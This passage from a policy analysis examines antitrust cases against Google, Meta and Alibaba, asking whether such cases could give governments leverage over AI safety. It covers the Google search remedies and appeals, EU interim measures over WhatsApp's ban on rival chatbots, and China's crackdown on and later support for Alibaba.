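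The two sides then spent three months arguing over which AI products the order covered. The government wanted to include anything that used generative AI. Google proposed several narrow categories that might have left out products other than Gemini and Google Assistant. The final judgment came on December 5, 2025, and Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025) describes it as a six-year framework. In it, Mehta took the government's wording but added a limit from Google's proposal. A product counts only if one of its main functions is to answer questions on a wide variety of topics from public information. That includes Gemini but leaves out AI features that do other jobs in Gmail, Photos and Drive. Mehta had said he would resolve doubts in the government's favor, so this narrowing is good evidence that he thought a remedy had to follow the violation closely.

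### Appeals and failed breakups

Both sides appealed. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court in Washington to uphold the verdict but stop Google from sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that had joined the case argued that Google would otherwise be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replied in October that it had simply competed on the merits and that doing so is never illegal. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

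Google and the federal and state enforcers are also fighting over compliance with Mehta's order. Google has told his court that the enforcers are demanding measures that go beyond the order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

The government has also failed to break up other parts of the big companies. In September 2026 the court in Virginia released Judge Leonie Brinkema's ruling refusing to make Google sell its advertising technology businesses, although she had found that it held illegal monopolies in that field too. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) complains that two judges have now found violations and left Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases.

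Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts to break up large technology companies. The third was the Federal Trade Commission's suit to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which a judge rejected in November 2025. Amazon and Apple still face trials. An official who threatened to break up one of these companies to win a concession on AI would be threatening a penalty that the courts have so far refused every time.

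### Meta's ban on rival chatbots

Meta added its assistant, Meta AI, to WhatsApp in March 2025. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation that July because it suspected Meta of imposing the assistant on WhatsApp's users (Italian Competition Authority). Other companies could reach the same users through the WhatsApp Business API, which connects a business's systems to the app. Airlines and shops use it for customer service, and OpenAI used it to offer ChatGPT.

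On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms of this interface to exclude general-purpose AI assistants from January 15, 2026. On December 24, the Italian Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while the investigation continued, according to the authority's *Meta AI* (2025). The authority considered the matter urgent because it thought that companies had an "unrepeatable" chance to train their models at this stage, and that Meta alone would have access to WhatsApp's enormous number of users (Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*). Meta called the order "fundamentally flawed" and said that AI chatbots had strained systems not designed for them (Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025)).

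The European Commission had opened its own case on December 4, at first covering the European Economic Area except Italy. In January, Meta went ahead there with its ban on rival AI assistants on WhatsApp, cutting off ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity, according to PPC Land's *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp*. The Commission sent Meta formal charges on February 9. Meta answered on March 2 and replaced the ban with a fee two days later, according to The Brussels Times' *EU escalates antitrust clash with Meta over WhatsApp AI assistant block* (2026). In April, the Commission told Meta that the fee had the same effect as the ban, and extended its case to Italy. Meta offered rivals a free month in May, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

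On June 9 the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access to WhatsApp on the terms that applied before October 2025 (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. The Commission had imposed interim measures only once before under its current competition rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019.

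### The arguments over free access

Meta's best argument was that a small French bakery taking croissant orders through WhatsApp would be "picking up the tab for OpenAI" (Newswav, *EU warns Meta WhatsApp AI fee breaches antitrust rules, orders rollback*). It is odd for a regulator to order free service for OpenAI, a company with billions of dollars in revenue. But Meta itself gave rival assistants free access until January 2026, ten months after it added its own assistant to WhatsApp. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026), the competition commissioner, Teresa Ribera, said that Meta had offered no convincing reason for the change and that the new fee was too high for competitors to sustain. Chan (2026) notes in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* that she did not say how high the fee was.

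The Commission published its full decision in October. The decision rejects Meta's claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

Meta had strong reasons to comply while it appealed. If it broke the competition order on who can offer a chatbot on WhatsApp, it could be fined up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, about $20 billion based on 2025 revenue, plus daily penalties of more than $27 million. The maximum fine for breaking the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which cover how Meta builds its own chatbot, would be much smaller, at about $6 billion.

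ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in Europe in July, according to Zazoom's *WhatsApp ChatGpt torna disponibile in Europa* (2026). Meta filed its appeal at the EU's General Court in August, according to its law firm, Slaughter and May. Meta has some reason for hope, because an EU court suspended an earlier interim order against the data company IMS Health in 2001 (Steptoe's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp to Competing AI Assistants*). In early December 2026, there was no known ruling on the appeal and the main investigation was still open.

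Meta's ownership of WhatsApp let it favor its own assistant by shutting out competitors, and also let the Commission intervene. OpenAI depended on Meta's platform to reach WhatsApp's users, and it lost that access, then regained it through a regulator. Microsoft's Copilot was also excluded, so integrated companies can be on opposite sides of such a case. Half of the complainants were American AI companies, according to Ribera, which makes it harder to describe the order as an attack on American technology.

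### Could a government trade a case for AI safety?

The AI terms in both cases concern competition and do not require Google or Meta to test a model for dangerous abilities, report an accident or delay a release. The closest the Google judgment comes to a security rule is requiring competitors that receive Google's data to protect it and pose no risk to national security.

The course of the search case doesn't suggest that officials used it to win concessions on AI. Trump's first administration filed the case, Biden's won the verdict, and Trump's second is asking for a tougher remedy while threatening Europe over its fines on Google. Google spent July 2026 promoting a standards body for AI, and the Justice Department filed its request for a tougher remedy at the end of that month. In late September Google's chief executive signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and a week later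 Google was still asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict. A private understanding might have softened some of the government's demands, but court filings would not reveal that.

Such a trade would also be hard to arrange, partly because the Justice Department could offer Google only part of what it wants. The department can drop its own appeal, but the states brought a separate suit and can continue without federal support. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tougher remedy would do Google 40 points of harm, and that the appeal for one has a 50 percent chance of success with federal support and 40 percent with the states alone. A federal withdrawal would reduce the expected harm by only 4 points, so Google would concede very little on AI to get it. A judge would also have to find that a settlement ending the federal case served the public interest.

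The settlement's terms would also be a problem. Companies can agree to more in a settlement than a court could impose, but the terms still have to relate to the subject of the lawsuit. Mehta declined to extend his order to an AI feature in Gmail because it had too little to do with search, and a duty to test Gemini for hacking abilities has even less to do with default deals. Google could promise the tests in a separate agreement with another department, but the court could not enforce that promise as part of the settlement.

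The European Commission enforces both competition law and the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so it could in principle go easier on Meta over WhatsApp if Meta signed the Code of Practice. But different commissioners and departments handle the two subjects, and EU courts can annul a decision if the Commission used its powers for a purpose other than the one they were granted for. A written offer would give Meta, or a competitor unhappy with the deal, strong evidence for a lawsuit, so officials who did make such a trade would avoid writing it down.

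Merger review offers a better opportunity, because the company needs an approval and usually needs it soon. In May 2025, for example, the Federal Communications Commission approved Verizon's purchase of Frontier, another telecoms company, a day after Verizon promised to end its diversity programs. The agency could ask for a promise unrelated to the merger because it applies a broad public interest test. The Justice Department and the FTC have a weaker basis for such demands, because they have to show in court that a merger would harm competition. But the example shows that officials in this administration will link unrelated subjects when the law allows it.

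### Caution without a trade

A company with a case pending may become more cooperative on AI even if nobody offers it anything. Its executives have reason to avoid another quarrel with the same government, and its lawyers will probably advise them to concede whatever matters least to the company. Meta replaced its WhatsApp ban with a fee, then offered the free month, before the Commission had ordered it to do anything. This is a small example of a company giving way while under investigation, but both concessions concerned the practice being investigated, so they are not evidence that the case made Meta more careful about AI in general.

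Among Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, a company's antitrust troubles are a poor guide to how far it cooperates on AI. When Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, it was waiting for a judge to decide whether it would have to sell Instagram and WhatsApp. It was still resisting federal reviews of its models in June 2026, the month of the Commission's order. Google had lost two monopoly cases and was more cooperative on both the code and the reviews. So were OpenAI and Anthropic, which faced no comparable government antitrust suit and gave federal testers access to their models well before Google did.

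Amazon fits the idea better. It warned officials about Anthropic's model while the FTC's monopoly suit against it was awaiting trial, and it might have welcomed the government's goodwill. But it had been on the phone with the White House about other business anyway, and no known evidence connects the warning to the lawsuit.

Changes in one company's behavior over time would be more convincing evidence. The most direct evidence would be internal emails in which executives discussed a safety commitment as a way to help with an antitrust case, and later lawsuits sometimes make such emails public. Without them, the timing of concessions can help. If a pending case makes a company cautious, it should cooperate more on AI when the case opens or a ruling approaches, and less once the danger has passed. The end of the FTC's case against Meta is a weak test because Meta had conceded so little on AI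 beforehand, but Google's appeal will be a better one. If Google wins and then becomes slower to give the government early access to new models, while OpenAI and Anthropic continue as before, the lawsuit was probably part of the reason for its earlier cooperation.

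## Alibaba as both target and national champion

Courts and the separation between agencies would make it hard for American and European officials to trade a competition case for a concession on AI. Chinese officials face fewer of these obstacles, because the Communist Party's leaders set priorities for the financial, competition and internet regulators, and large companies seldom fight those regulators in court. From 2020 to 2023, regulators investigated and fined Alibaba, the Chinese company most like Amazon or Google, and forced its payments affiliate to restructure. The government now treats Alibaba as a national champion in AI, but still decides which foreign chips the company may buy.

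### From shopping sites to chips

Alibaba started in online commerce and still runs the Taobao and Tmall shopping sites. According to the German broadcaster DW, it owned a third of Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay, when the crackdown began. Alibaba also rents out computing power, designs the Zhenwu AI chips and develops the Qwen models.

AI now accounts for much of Alibaba's growth. In the quarter from July to September 2026, its revenue from AI cloud and computing services rose 53 percent to nearly 61 billion yuan ($9 billion), according to *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026). That was about 22 percent of its total revenue, which grew only 10 percent. Capital spending rose 60 percent to 50.5 billion yuan.

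### The halted share sale and the antitrust fine

In October 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, who controlled Ant, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Ant was days away from what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. The regulators responded within two weeks, and over the next three years the pressure spread across the group.

| Date | Authority | Business | Action | Legal basis |
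|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2020 | Shanghai Stock Exchange | Ant | Suspended the Shanghai part of a $35 billion share sale | Article 26 of the rules on registering new listings |
| April 10, 2021 | State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) | Online shopping | Fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) | Articles 17, 47 and 49 of the Anti-Monopoly Law |
| April 12, 2021 | Central bank and three other financial regulators | Payments, lending and funds | Ordered Ant to restructure as a financial holding company | Financial licensing, credit-reporting and capital rules |
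| December 2021 | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Cloud | Suspended a cybersecurity partnership for six months | Duty to report software flaws |
| July 7, 2023 | Financial regulators | Ant | Fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan ($984 million) | Laws on consumer protection, payments, money laundering and other subjects |

The central bank had a reasonable case against Ant. In an interview with The Wire China, the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains that officials had watched other private financial groups collapse and feared having to rescue a much bigger one. Ant used money from state-owned banks to lend to consumers while bearing little of the risk. Regulators had been tightening the rules since 2018 and wanted Ant to hold more capital. In Zhang's account, Ant hurried to go public before the rules tightened further, and presented itself as a technology company to get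 a higher valuation. Just before the share sale, it was worth about $320 billion, more than JPMorgan.

The central bank and three other financial regulators summoned Ma on November 2, as Fortune (2020) reported, and the exchange suspended the listing the next day. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* gives the summons and a change in the regulation of financial technology as the two reasons why Ant might no longer qualify. The meeting therefore gave the exchange legal grounds to act.

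The antitrust case concerned Alibaba's practice of stopping merchants from selling on competing sites. SAMR raided the company on December 24, 2020, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, and fined it 107 days later. Mondaq, a legal news site, reports that the fine was 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China. The law allowed up to 10 percent. SAMR also sent the company a letter of "administrative guidance" and required it to confirm its compliance for three years.

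Alibaba did not contest the charges or the fine. It received the formal charges on April 6 and waived its right to comment, offer a defense or ask for a hearing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba*, so SAMR could issue its decision four days later. The company had 60 days to appeal but immediately accepted the fine, according to JURIST's *China fines Alibaba $2.75 billion in nation’s largest antitrust penalty* (2021). Google, which the US Justice Department sued two months before the raid on Alibaba, was still appealing in December 2026.

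### How the agencies worked together

Two days after the raid, the same four financial regulators met Ant. They told it to return to its origins in payments, get a license for its credit-reporting business and set up a financial holding company with enough capital. The following April they met Ant again, two days after the antitrust fine, and announced a detailed plan. *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (Pekingnology, 2021), a newsletter with translations of the official statements, lists the plan's main parts. Ant had to separate Alipay from its consumer loans, give up its exclusive hold on customers' credit data and shrink its huge money-market fund. The day after that meeting, SAMR, the internet regulator and the tax authority summoned 34 technology companies.

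Each agency stayed within its own field, with the financial regulators handling Ant's loans and SAMR handling the shopping sites. They coordinated by following the same instructions from the Party leadership. In the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*, Pan explains the talks with Ant by citing Party meetings that had called for stronger action against monopolies and "disorderly capital expansion". The agencies therefore did not have to bargain with each other to combine their threats, and Alibaba could not expect one regulator to restrain the rest.

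Regulators acted against the cloud business later and less severely. In December 2021 MIIT suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud on sharing information about security threats. The Hindu reports that the unit had not promptly told the ministry about a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used open-source software library. No known evidence connects this complaint to the campaign against Ant.

Alibaba's influence was poorly suited to resisting a campaign from the top. Zhang describes how Chinese technology companies lobby through seats in political bodies, academics who advise regulators, and investors with state backing or family ties to senior politicians. Such investors had been a "protective shield" against individual officials, but they did not save Ant's share sale. Ant's restructuring may have been slower because Alipay was popular, since regulators promised to keep its services running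 normally, but that popularity did not change what Ant had to do.

The restructuring took more than two years. In January 2023 Ant changed its voting rights so that nobody, including Ma, controlled it (Fan, 2023, *Regulators fine Ant Group 7.12b yuan for violations*). The campaign ended that July with a fine of 7.12 billion yuan, and the regulators announced a return to "normal supervision". The fine covered violations in six areas of law, from corporate governance to fund sales (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Ant could manage the payment, which was less than the 9.6 billion yuan it had earned in a single quarter (Fortune, 2023). Ma lost far more through the failed share sale and the loss of control over the company.

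Other companies' experiences suggest that Alibaba's breadth did not cause its harsh treatment. Tencent is about as broad, with games, payments, a cloud and the WeChat app, and regulators fined its payments arm 2.99 billion yuan, less than half of what they fined Ant on the same day. Narrower companies could fare much worse. When the government banned for-profit tutoring in core school subjects in July 2021, firms that did little else lost most of their business. Alibaba's many businesses gave regulators more targets, but they also kept the company profitable while Ant restructured.

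None of the demands in the table concerned the safety of AI models. The campaign is evidence of how much pressure the government could apply to an integrated company, but it does not show officials using that pressure to win a concession on AI.

### What changed in the generative AI rules

Alibaba's older businesses affected China's first AI rules. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, drafted the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms. SAMR joined as a co-signatory, and the final text gained a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices. Another clause, which protects workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm, followed a magazine exposé about delivery drivers who ran red lights to meet the deadlines of two apps, Meituan and Alibaba's Ele.me. A company that only built models would have had much less to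 do with either clause.

By contrast, the rules on generative AI became much softer between the strict draft the CAC published on April 11, 2023, and the final version seven agencies issued on July 10. The table compares Huang, Toner and colleagues' translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), with the translated final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

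| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Included research and development | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people |
| Output | Had to be true and accurate | Providers take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| Training data | Providers had to ensure that it was true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers take effective measures to improve these qualities |
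| Prohibited output | Retraining or similar steps within three months to prevent a repeat | Prompt removal, correction and a report to regulators, with no three-month limit |
| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | Ban removed |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law applied | No separate fine, but penalties under other laws remain |

Some of these changes made the rules possible to follow, because a developer could not have guaranteed that everything its chatbot wrote was true. The draft's maximum fine was never an important threat, since the antitrust fine on Alibaba was about 180,000 times as large.

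*China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (Sun and Zeng) attributes several changes to feedback from companies and legal experts. It names Baidu, Xiaomi, SenseTime, YITU, Megvii and CloudWalk, along with research institutes linked to MIIT. Alibaba is not listed, though it may have commented privately. Most of the listed companies are AI specialists with no large cloud or shopping business, so there is little reason to credit the softening to integrated companies' bargaining power.

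The other agencies seem to have mattered at least as much. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the CAC circulates a draft among ministries before and after public comment, and bargains with those whose signatures it wants. The six new signatories included MIIT, the science ministry and the national planning agency, all responsible for developing the technology. Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, reads the final text as a victory for the officials who favored growth. The economy was weak, more than 20 percent of young people were unemployed in June 2023, and investors had lost over $1 trillion during the technology crackdown. The government therefore had reason to reassure AI companies before any of them asked, which was a form of structural power held by the whole industry.

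By September 4, 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had approval to offer their services to the public. The stand-alone labs MiniMax, Zhipu and Baichuan were among the first to launch, and Alibaba opened its Qwen chatbot about two weeks after them.

### Alibaba's return to favor

In August 2024 SAMR announced that Alibaba had completed its three years of compliance, with good results. The most public sign of a change came on February 17, 2025, when Xi Jinping met leading private entrepreneurs in Beijing and Ma sat in the front row. A week later Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous decade. A law to protect and promote private business took effect that May.

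The timing suggests that Alibaba wanted to show support for government policy, but it also had strong commercial reasons to invest. The month before, the Chinese lab DeepSeek had released a low-cost model that rivaled American ones, and demand for computing was rising. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended the same meeting, so a company could win official approval without owning a cloud business or a shopping site.

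Alibaba had a role in national AI plans before the crackdown. In 2017 the science ministry chose it to lead work on AI for cities, and assigned self-driving cars to Baidu and medical imaging to Tencent. The broader "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027, which will require a lot of cloud computing and cheap models. Alibaba sells cloud computing and gives many Qwen models away. State-owned companies now also buy its chips. In September 2025 state television showed a China Unicom data center that used them.

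Alibaba's breadth probably did help here. A government that wants the whole economy to adopt AI, on Chinese hardware where possible, gets more from a company with chips, a cloud and models than from a lab that has only models.

### Permission to buy chips

The Chinese government limited Alibaba's choice of chip suppliers even while supporting the company. It wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips, while their engineers generally prefer Nvidia's. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls.

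The government relaxed its position a year later. *China reportedly may let Alibaba and ByteDance buy new Nvidia chips* (2026) repeats a report by The Information that in September 2026 the technology ministry asked companies how many of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 chips they wanted and what for, and told some of them that it intended to approve the purchases. The United States had cleared sales of the more powerful H200 earlier in the year, but ByteDance and Tencent had to keep their first shipments in Hong Kong. The ministry still kept the power to decide case by case, and it learned from the companies' answers what each planned to build.

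Some Chinese companies had also been training models on advanced chips that they rented in other countries, and in mid-November 2026 the Trump administration moved to restrict this. Chan describes the new rules as issued, while EconoTimes' *Alibaba Faces Proposed U.S. Chip Curbs as Cloud Growth Comes Into Focus* (2026) calls them drafts. Alibaba warned that the rules could affect its data center plans abroad. According to Ganglani's *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (2026), Tencent's president, Martin Lau, admitted that training the company's next model would take longer.

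Alibaba had tried to influence the American rules as well. A congressional committee found that it and ByteDance had, through Nvidia, suggested edits to the conditions the Commerce Department proposed in early 2026 for sales of Nvidia's chips, according to The News International's *Alibaba, ByteDance’s unexpected role in US Nvidia chip policy revealed* (2026). The companies' value as customers gave them a way to comment on a foreign government's export controls, but it is unclear whether the department adopted any of their edits.

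Designing its own chips makes Alibaba less vulnerable to both governments. Its chief executive called the Zhenwu V900, announced in September 2026, the most powerful AI chip in China. If Beijing blocks a purchase from Nvidia, Alibaba can use more of its own chips and sell computing to competitors with the same problem. A lab without a chip business has to find another supplier. But Alibaba depends on outside factories to make its chips, and its interest in Nvidia's chips suggests that its own are not yet a full replacement.

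### Two explanations for the swing

Zhang attributes both the crackdown and the leniency to the incentives of Chinese officials. They answer to their superiors, and courts and voters do little to restrain them. When the leadership favors an industry, regulators avoid appearing to oppose the leadership, so they let problems grow. When it signals a crackdown, they compete to show loyalty and protect their jurisdiction. Companies rarely resist, and the campaign goes too far. The damage to investment then persuades the leadership to relax, and the cycle begins again. Zhang places AI at the lenient start of a cycle and predicted in 2024 that regulators would protect the large developers. As of early December 2026, no campaign like that of 2020 is known to have targeted these developers.

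Other scholars put more weight on the Party's wish for control. The political scientists Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai describe a "party-state capitalism" in which the Party's political survival takes priority over economic growth. On this view, the crackdown reminded very rich founders that the Party was in charge, and the later support came on its terms. Zhang considers it too simple to call the crackdown a deliberate assault on private business, because regulators had legitimate reasons to act in each case.

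The central bank's work on financial technology before Ma's speech and the speed of the retreat once the economy weakened both support Zhang's account. The control reading better explains why the government kept the rules that protect its authority even as it gave up those that would have slowed its AI companies. Ma did not regain control of Ant. Public AI services still have to uphold "core socialist values", and those that could influence opinion still need a security assessment. State-backed funds hold small "golden shares" in some media platforms. These shares come with a board seat and can carry a veto over major decisions, though Zhang thinks outsiders exaggerate their power.

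The two accounts therefore disagree more about why the leaders started the campaign than about how it worked. According to a review of Zhang's book, *High Wire* (2025), the crackdown's two main consequences were the retreat of the private sector and the advance of the administrative state. Overzealous officials could have caused these outcomes, or the leaders could have intended them.

The two explanations make different predictions about AI. If Zhang is right, a serious accident could turn today's leniency into another rush of enforcement, with each agency looking for a reason to punish Alibaba. If control matters most, the danger to the company comes from political disloyalty, and regulators might respond only modestly to a technical failure that threatens nobody's authority.

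### What carries over to democracies

Alibaba gave way quickly because the threats against it were credible. The agencies had legal powers, no court was likely to stop them, and they had the same aim. The main limit on the agencies was the harm to China itself, which grew until the government eased off. In the terms of the worked example, exposure outweighed dependence in 2020, but dependence carried more weight by 2023. The slump, the release of ChatGPT and the contest with the United States all came between the two periods, so comparing the periods cannot isolate the effect of any one cause.

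American agencies do not change direction together, as China's did with Alibaba. Alibaba was mostly a target and then mostly a champion, while Google is both at once, because the administration that defends it against European fines is also pursuing it in court at home. This division protects Google from a coordinated attack, but it also prevents the company's allies in the White House from ending its legal problems.

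The closest American parallels are decisions that one official can make alone, such as the commerce secretary's order to Anthropic. The company obeyed it almost as quickly as Alibaba accepted its fine. But Anthropic could also sue the Pentagon and criticize it in public, whereas Ma stayed out of public view for nearly three months after his speech.
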